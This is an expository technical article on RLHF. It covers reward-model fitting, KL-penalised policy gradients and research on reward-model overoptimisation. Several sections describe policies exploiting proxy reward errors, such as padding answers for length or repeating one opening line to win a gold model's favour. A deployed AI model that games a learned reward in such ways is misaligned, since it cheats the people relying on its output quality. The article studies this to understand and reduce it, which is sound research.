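# How learned reward models and policy gradients fail far from the training data

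## Reward models, policy gradients and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, towards qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or good style. People compare pairs of outputs, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the system so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model. Before these steps, developers usually train the language model to follow instructions (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

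The policy is the system being trained, formally a probability distribution over outputs y given an input, or prompt, x. The true reward, meaning the quality the designers want, is usually not observed during training, so the reward model's score serves as a proxy. Developers fit the reward model on one set of outputs, then use it to train a policy that produces different ones. Far from the fitted data, the scores may be wrong, and the policy gradient computed from them may be small, erratic or reversed. Proposed remedies either lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain or build domain knowledge into the reward or the policy.

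### Fitting scores to comparisons

To build a reward model for text, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add a linear layer that turns the final internal representation into a single number, r(x, y). Each training example holds a prompt, the output that a labeller preferred and the output that the labeller rejected. The usual link between scores and choices is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

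P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose one answer scores 3 and the other 1. The gap is 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that labellers will choose the higher-scored answer about 88 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the labeller chose the higher-scored answer and 2.13 if the labeller chose the other. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 for either choice. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is linear in a set of features, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' features.

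The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 points to every answer to one prompt does not change any predicted choice, so a score of 3 has no absolute meaning and the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that this freedom in the zero point is harmless under the training objective described below, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt lead to the same optimal policy.

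A more damaging ambiguity arises when the training comparisons don't separate one feature from another. Suppose a reward model computes a weighted sum of accuracy and length, and in every training pair the more accurate answer is also longer, with equal differences in the two features. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 then produce identical reward gaps on every pair and identical losses, but they give different rewards for padding that adds no accuracy. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't separate these weights, and held-out pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem. Real reward models have thousands of features, but their training data leaves the same kind of gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses length as an example: labellers prefer detailed answers because the terse ones leave out qualifications, and the reward model learns to treat length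 as a predictor of quality.

### The objective and its optimum

Developers rarely maximise the proxy reward alone. The standard objective also charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy π₀, which is the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation E is taken over prompts and over outputs sampled from the current policy π. The second term contains the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, and β sets the penalty per nat. In practice, as Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers subtract β times the log ratio from each output's score and use the result as the reward.

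This objective has an exact optimum, which we can call q:

q(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into J turns the objective for each prompt into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q). Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is q. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

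When β is small, the exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If the reference policy produces two answers equally often and their scores differ by one point, the optimal policy favours the better-scored answer by 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. The exponential amplifies errors in the score in the same way. For example, the reference policy might produce a particular output once in a million samples. If the reward model overrates that output by 1.4 points while scoring everything else alike, then at β = 0.1 its weight grows by a factor of e¹⁴, about 1.2 million, and the optimal policy produces it more than half the time.

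No training run computes q directly, because nobody can enumerate all possible texts, so Zhao treats the formula as an idealisation. A run would have to sample that one-in-a-million output before it could reinforce it. The objective therefore pulls the policy towards the optimum, but how far a run gets depends on the gradient.

### The policy gradient

Write θ for the policy's parameters and ∇ for the derivative with respect to them. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises expected reward fastest. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the algorithm cannot differentiate the score through the sampled words. It uses an identity instead. Because the derivative of log π is ∇π/π, we have ∇π = π∇log π, and for a given prompt

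∇E[r] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

where the sums run over all outputs. The last expression is an average over the policy's own outputs, which sampling can estimate: draw N outputs, score them, multiply each score by the direction that would make that output more likely, and average. This is the REINFORCE estimator, the ancestor of the methods now in use. The score enters as a plain number, and the estimate carries information only about outputs that the policy actually produced.

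The gradient estimate is noisy when it uses raw rewards. If two answers score 10 and 11, the update strongly raises the probability of both, and chance differences in how often each was sampled can outweigh the difference in their scores. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward reduces this noise. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged for any b that does not depend on the sampled output, because probabilities sum to one and so E[b∇log π] = b Σ ∇π(y) = b∇(Σ π(y)) = b∇1 = 0. With a baseline of 10.5, the two answers get −0.5 and +0.5, and the estimate varies far less from one sample to the next. The baseline also removes the arbitrary zero point that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves in the scores for each prompt.

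Reward minus baseline is the advantage. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one less likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the dominant algorithm in the early large systems, trains an additional network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as its baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, drops that network. It samples a group of outputs to the same prompt and takes the group's mean score as the baseline, and in its standard form it then divides by the group's standard deviation. Here are the advantages for one invented group of four, whose mean score is 1.0:

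| Output | Score | Score minus group mean | Score minus mean of the other three | Score minus group mean, divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.00 | +1.33 | +1.63 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.82 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.67 | −0.82 |

The group mean includes the output's own score, which slightly violates the condition on b. Lambert explains that leaving that score out satisfies the condition and makes the estimator exactly unbiased. For a group of K outputs, the resulting advantages are K/(K−1) times those computed with the plain group mean. With four outputs, the plain group mean therefore shrinks the expected gradient by a quarter without changing its direction.

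Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.61 here, removes the scale of the scores. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, at 0.020, 0.010, 0.005 and 0.005, the last column would be the same. With a learned reward model, differences that small may be only fitting error, but the division gives them the same weight as a real difference in quality. The choice of formula also matters, since computing the standard deviation with K−1 in place of K would give A an advantage of 1.41. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among the factors that affect the estimate's variability and usefulness. When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes, and the group contributes no reward gradient.

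PPO and GRPO both clip the objective. Once an update has moved the probability of a sampled token by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, the clipped objective becomes flat and no longer encourages further movement. The algorithm measures that fraction from the policy that generated the current batch, so clipping limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from π₀. The KL penalty does discourage moving far from π₀, but Lambert reports that many developers have switched it off in training for reasoning, where a program can often check the answer and a learned reward model is not always used.

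### Distribution shift

In the standard pipeline, labellers compare outputs that the model produced before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is meant to change which outputs are common, so the reward model must then score outputs from a distribution it was not fitted to. This difference between the distributions is the distribution shift. Zhao defines a corresponding "reward-model generalization gap" as the mismatch between how well the reward model predicts preferences on the distribution behind the comparisons and on the outputs of the optimised policy.

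A policy gradient shifts the policy towards outputs that score well, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. With each update, overrated outputs become more frequent and underrated ones rarer, which leaves fewer chances to discover that they were underrated. In the example with the padded answers, a reward model that relied on length would steer the policy towards padding, even though its training pairs held no evidence for or against it. Liu and colleagues describe the outcome as a policy that exploits the reward model's weaknesses without any real gain in alignment. Overoptimisation is further training that raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

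*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) uses a KL penalty partly to keep the policy from moving too far from the range where the learned reward is valid. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) and Rafailov and colleagues give the same reason for the penalty. In one version of the 2019 work, the researchers also collected new samples throughout training and periodically retrained the reward model.

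The KL penalty is imprecise for this purpose, though, because KL divergence compares the probabilities two policies give to outputs and doesn't take into account what the reward model has learned. A policy that always gives one reply, which the reference policy gave one time in a hundred, has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and labellers may well have examined that reply many times. Another policy could have the same divergence because it always uses a mannerism that appeared in one per cent of the reference outputs but that no labelled pair ever isolated. Both policies receive the same penalty, even though the reward model's score is more reliable for the first.

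### Bias and noise

A policy gradient computed from a learned reward can go wrong through bias or through noise, and the two call for different treatment. Write the learned score as r = R + e, where R is the true reward and e the reward model's error. The expected gradient then splits into two parts:

E[r∇log π] = E[R∇log π] + E[e∇log π]

The part with R is the gradient the designers want. The part with e is bias, and it does not depend on the number of sampled outputs. By the baseline argument, an error that is the same for every output to a prompt drops out, so only errors that differ between outputs to the same prompt bias the gradient. An estimator with a leave-one-out baseline is unbiased for the gradient of the proxy reward, but it can still be biased for the gradient of the true reward.

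If the reward model overrates output D in the earlier group of four by 3 points, D scores 3.5 and the group mean rises to 1.75. D's advantage goes from −0.50 to +1.75, while that of A, still the best output, drops from +1.00 to +0.25. The error changes all four advantages because the outputs share the group mean as a baseline.

Noise is the variation in the estimated gradient from one batch of outputs to the next. It exists even when every score is correct. If the outputs are independent, noise shrinks in proportion to the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many outputs. A toy policy with a single parameter θ and two possible answers shows how noise differs from errors in the reward model's scores. The right answer has a true reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and the policy gives the right answer with probability p = σ(θ). The gradient is p(1 − p) times the right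 answer's score minus the wrong answer's score. At p = 0.5 with correct scores, it is +0.25. If the reward model scores the wrong answer 1.4 and the right one still 1, the gradient becomes −0.10. More samples would make the estimate of that figure more precise but wouldn't correct its sign.

With the correct scores restored and p = 0.01, the gradient is small, about 0.01, but points in the right direction. A one-sample estimate without a baseline equals 0.99 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is about ten times the gradient. It takes about a hundred samples just to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient. If the samples are drawn in groups of four, 96 per cent of the groups would contain only wrong answers.

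Larger groups, more samples and better baselines reduce noise but don't correct bias. They can even make matters worse, because a policy that follows a wrong reward with less noise moves more steadily in the wrong direction. Correcting the bias requires new information about the true reward, such as fresh labels on the policy's current outputs, or a reason to trust the existing scores less.

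## Experiments with a simulated human judge

To measure overoptimisation, a researcher needs the true reward of a policy's outputs at every stage of training. Getting this from human judges is expensive, because neighbouring policies differ so little that each estimate takes many comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, and other researchers have since reused the design.

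The large reward model, called the gold model, labels pairs of outputs, and a smaller reward model, the proxy, learns only from those labels. The researchers optimise a policy against the proxy, then score the policy's outputs with the gold model. The proxy has to be weaker because a perfect copy of the gold model would leave no error to study. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) justifies the setup by comparing a small model imitating a powerful one to a large reward model imitating human judgement, which is even more complex.

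A gold model can also label new outputs at any point in a run. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained policies with a variant of GRPO and checked every 50 steps how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the policy's current outputs the same way. Human judges would have to label new outputs for each check.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

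Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models already trained to follow instructions. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers kept 10,000 of these pairs for testing. They shifted all scores so that the initial policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

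The experiments used two methods to optimise against each proxy. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the initial policy produces n outputs for a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is the answer. The policy's parameters don't change, but the selected answers follow a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs.

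With both methods the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward went on rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two short formulas described the average gold reward R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails close to the start of training.

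The curves average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less orderly. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 returned the usual answer, "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's.

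### Where the peak lies

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero and the gold reward is a²/(4b). The curve returns to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak. Beyond that point, the selected answers get lower gold-model scores than an unselected answer from the initial policy.

Gao and colleagues show their fitted constants only in plots, so the following table uses the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25. With these values, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats.

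| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. The curve is flat around the peak, so a developer who chose 1,000 samples instead of 147 would lose little reward but waste a lot of computation. The loss of reward becomes serious only at much larger n.

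For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b·d. It falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, so its decline is more drawn out.

Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach the same gold reward and before that reward starts to fall. Best-of-n selects among outputs of the initial policy, whereas each reinforcement learning step builds on the previous one. A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

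Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs outside the proxy's training distribution, where the relation between the two scores weakens. Independent Gaussian noise would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score suggests. The curves are consistent with the explanation Gao and colleagues give, but do not separate it from other possible causes.

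### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and later peaks. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of proxy parameters. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a could be used for every proxy, and only b had to change, falling as the proxies grew. Because the peak distance is exponential in a/b, a modest fall in b moves the peak much further out. For example, if b falls by a third and a/b rises from 2 to 3, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4.

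More comparisons also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A proxy that always gave equal scores would have a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. The researchers noted that larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier, which contradicted other internal findings and might be an artefact of their setup.

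The size of the policy made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with several KL penalty coefficients and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a shorter distance, which had the same effect on gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early. At a given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. This suggests that the penalty can keep a run from going past the peak in gold reward but cannot raise that peak, though the researchers warned that the finding could be particularly sensitive to the training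 settings.

Fresh labels might do so. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, retraining the proxy before each round, and suppose the constants stay the same and the distances add up. The total gold reward is then

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term, b·d·log k, is the benefit of retraining. Under these assumptions, both the peak distance and the peak reward are k times larger, because each round can proceed to its own peak. The gain cannot keep growing with k indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail for very short rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models matched the benchmark's true preferences more closely,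 although policies initialised in some ways often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It inverts the formula for the optimal policy, so that β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training needs no sampled outputs and no policy gradient, so one might expect DPO to avoid overoptimisation.

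Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, which has a logistic loss, and two related methods, IPO, which has a quadratic loss, and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β with each method, then used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summaries beat those in the dataset.

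For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once. Of the three methods, IPO was the least prone to overoptimisation. The formula Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d did about as well, and the best-of-n formula has that form, so these data are not enough to choose between the two formulas.

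In this study, people supplied the training comparisons and GPT-4 served only as the final judge. The rise and fall therefore does not depend on training with synthetic labels. However, part of the fall could come from GPT-4 and the labellers disagreeing about what makes a good summary.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose the data for one prompt contain two contradictory comparisons, y₁ over y₂ and y₂ over y₁, and the reference policy gives both answers equal probability. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. A policy that gives each answer 50 per cent therefore minimises the loss, but so does one that gives each 1 per cent and puts the other 98 per cent on a third answer that appears in no comparison. In a small artificial environment with a single training comparison,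 all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

The same pattern can occur without a reward model fitted to comparisons. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from grading answers against lists of criteria. On medical questions unlike the training prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent.

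### How much reward a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean rule for how this affected their constants. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). They ask how much gold reward any policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the base policy is at most K.

Their mathematical model is deliberately simple. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ has nothing to do with the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula.) Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The choice of pairs to compare does not depend on the rewards or on the prompt that will come later. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, so it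 earns μ on average. An informed policy sees the M labels and the relevant responses before it chooses. Its average gain over μ, written Δ, satisfies

Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The bound combines two separate limits, one from the KL budget and one from the data. The smaller of the two applies.

**The limit from the KL budget.** For any policy and any positive number t, a standard inequality states that t times the average gain is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t(R − μ)) under the base policy. It is the same fact that gave the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, with 1/t in the role of β. Since the base policy chooses without regard to reward, that average is at most exp(t²σ²/2), the value for a Gaussian. Dividing by t gives

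Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This inequality holds for every t, so we can choose the value that minimizes the right-hand side, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K). This accounts for the square root in the early, rising part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

**The limit from the data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. For every other response the policy has no information, and its expected reward is still μ. The gain can therefore be no larger than that of a policy which knew the exact reward of every compared response and always picked the best relevant one, or fell back on an average response if all of them were below μ. Call the excess of this best choice Z. On average at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

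E[exp(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM · exp(t²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2)

Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of Z is at most log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. This bound has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The logarithm appears because the largest of N Gaussian draws lies only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the bound. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For a given prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the relevant responses at random and chooses the highest ranked. When K and the data are both large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Noisy labels change the constants but not the form, because ranking responses by the share of comparisons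 they win still works well when there are many comparisons.

### What a hundredfold increase in data adds

The table below gives the limit set by the data for two values of p, assuming the KL budget is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons M | Largest gain if p = 1 | Largest gain if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | 2.87σ |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 4.17σ |
| 30,000,000 | 5.98σ | 5.16σ |

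With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the largest possible gain by 24 per cent, and another hundredfold increase adds 16 per cent. If the gain grew with the square root of M, each of these steps would multiply it by ten. With p = 0.01, the first step raises the gain by more, 45 per cent, because few of the compared responses are relevant to any one prompt, which makes the early data effectively scarcer.

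The same formula suggests that the data cannot support optimising with a KL budget much above log(pM). A hundredfold increase in data raises log(pM) by only log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

The theorem gives an upper bound on gold reward but does not predict that gold reward will fall. The proof that this bound can be reached uses a proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the labels, which is exactly μ for every response the data do not cover. Extra KL budget neither raises nor lowers the gold reward of a policy optimised against such a proxy. The fall in the experiments requires a proxy that gives high scores to responses the data do not cover, as trained neural networks sometimes do.

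### Testing the logarithm

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts that users had typed into a public chatbot comparison site and sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. They paired these responses, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on datasets of different sizes, starting at 600 comparisons. For the evaluation, they sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

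They optimised with best-of-N and with policy tilting. Tilting reweights the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores, which approximates the optimum of the KL-penalised objective without training a policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward across all optimisation strengths and fitted a straight line to these peaks as a function of √(log M).

With noise-free labels, the line explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation between proxies (R² between 0.970 and 0.992). When the researchers instead drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, about a third of them differed from the noise-free ones, and R² ranged from 0.947 to 0.963. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with best-of-N and noise-free labels, a linear fit in √M had an R² of 0.803, compared with 0.571 for a linear fit in M.

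These results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. A line in log M reached 0.990 where √(log M) reached 0.992, and it fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two functions have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they are made to agree at both ends, they differ in between by at most about 4 per cent of the total rise. Statistical tests did favour √(log M) for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

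Several features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to real training. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the effect of more comparisons cannot be separated from the effect of more varied ones. They used the gold model's scores to find each peak, which a developer without access to the true reward cannot do. The gold rewards were also not Gaussian. In the four prompts that the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail on the low side.

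Best-of-N and tilting apply the proxy's scores to a fixed pool of responses and update no parameters, so gradient noise played no part in these experiments. Both methods are also limited to responses that the reference policy already produces. Choosing the best of 8,192 responses corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.0 nats from the reference policy, and a response that this policy gives once in a million samples will rarely be in the pool. Reinforcement learning can make such responses common over many updates, but it can also fail to reach a good response because the gradient is too noisy. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

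### How far the gold model can stand in for people

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did train policies, using creative writing as the task, and their results show how much depends on the choice of gold model. They trained a gold model of 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as preferred. It agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used its labels on further pairs to train proxies of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

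These proxies were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered directly. In each training step, the policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, a proxy chose between them, and a DPO update trained the policy on that choice. The gold model then compared stories from different stages and runs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

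At every size, the reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model on more of the held-out pairs than the direct proxies did. Yet the direct proxies produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings, and their average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points. Similarly, one reasoning proxy agreed with the gold model on 79.2 per cent of held-out pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3 per cent after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Proxy size still mattered. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, moving from a direct proxy of 4 billion to one of 14 billion raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719.

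However, the direct proxies' advantage may come partly from the judge. The gold model also answered directly and came from the same family of models, so it may share preferences with them that a human reader would not. When the researchers had a different, larger model compare stories from the best policies in two of the settings, those trained with direct proxies won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm or rule out an advantage. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the worse results.

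Gao and colleagues noted that their design measures the error between the proxy and its labels but not the error between the labels and what people want, for example when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to meet the request. Overoptimisation against human labels includes both errors, so a safe distance measured with a gold model could be too large for a real system.

A gold model can also miss a fault that readers would notice quickly. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, the policy and proxy each had 4 billion parameters. The policy trained with the direct proxy received its highest gold rating at a stage when 94 per cent of its stories began with the same line.

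## Accuracy on unfamiliar data and reports from production training

Researchers can also test a reward model without training a policy against it. They give it pairs of answers ranked by people or a strong language model. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, and random guessing would reach 50 per cent. Held-out pairs from the training source show how well the reward model learned that source. To measure the effect of distribution shift, researchers use pairs with new prompts, new subjects or answers from other models.

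### Explicit and implicit reward models

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared two ways of getting scores from the same preference data. An explicit reward model is the usual network with a scoring layer. An implicit one is the scaled log ratio that stands in for the reward in DPO. After DPO training, anyone with the trained and reference policies can score a new answer by computing this ratio.

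Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on one of three preference datasets, starting from language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, where the explicit model did better in 52 per cent of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90 per cent. Across five shifted settings, they report that the implicit models' accuracy dropped by a mean of 3 per cent and a maximum of 7 per cent, apparently relative to the explicit models. Testing only on held-out pairs from the training dataset would not have revealed this difference.

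Moving to another dataset changes the prompts and the answers together, so the researchers also varied them separately. To shift the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had ranked. To shift the answers, they kept the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and generated new answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, before and after preference training. GPT-4 ranked the new answers. This second test is closer to reinforcement learning, where the prompts can stay the same while the policy's answers change. The explicit model did better in both tests.

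The difference also affected training. In repeated rounds of DPO, a reward model ranked new answers from a 2-billion-parameter policy, which was then trained on those rankings. The policy started with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1 per cent against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark. After two rounds, it reached 13.9 per cent with the explicit model and 11.1 per cent with the implicit model, so the explicit model produced nearly four times the gain. Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture that could explain this, namely that learning to write preferred answers is harder than learning to recognise them.

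### What a benchmark score predicts

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models before choosing one for training. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, became a poor guide as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench and tested how well its scores predict downstream performance. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70 per cent of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench.

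The researchers then put reward models to work in two ways, using the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. For best-of-16 sampling, they used 113 reward models to select answers on seven tasks. The benchmark score correlated strongly with the results, at 0.87. For PPO, they trained policies with 17 reward models and measured the average score on nine tasks, and here the benchmark was much less useful. The untrained policy scored 54.1 on these nine tasks. Six of the 17 reward models show the pattern:

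| Starting point of the reward model | Comparisons used to train it | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 | Tulu, with labels flipped | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 | Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
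| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Reward models that started from a Tulu model and were trained on Tulu comparisons, with or without the Skywork set, had benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.7, but PPO produced similar policies with all of them, scoring between 59.5 and 60.7. Only the very poor reward models, which the researchers deliberately trained on flipped labels, led to clearly worse policies. The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 was also the best at choosing among 16 samples, yet PPO with it hardly improved the policy.

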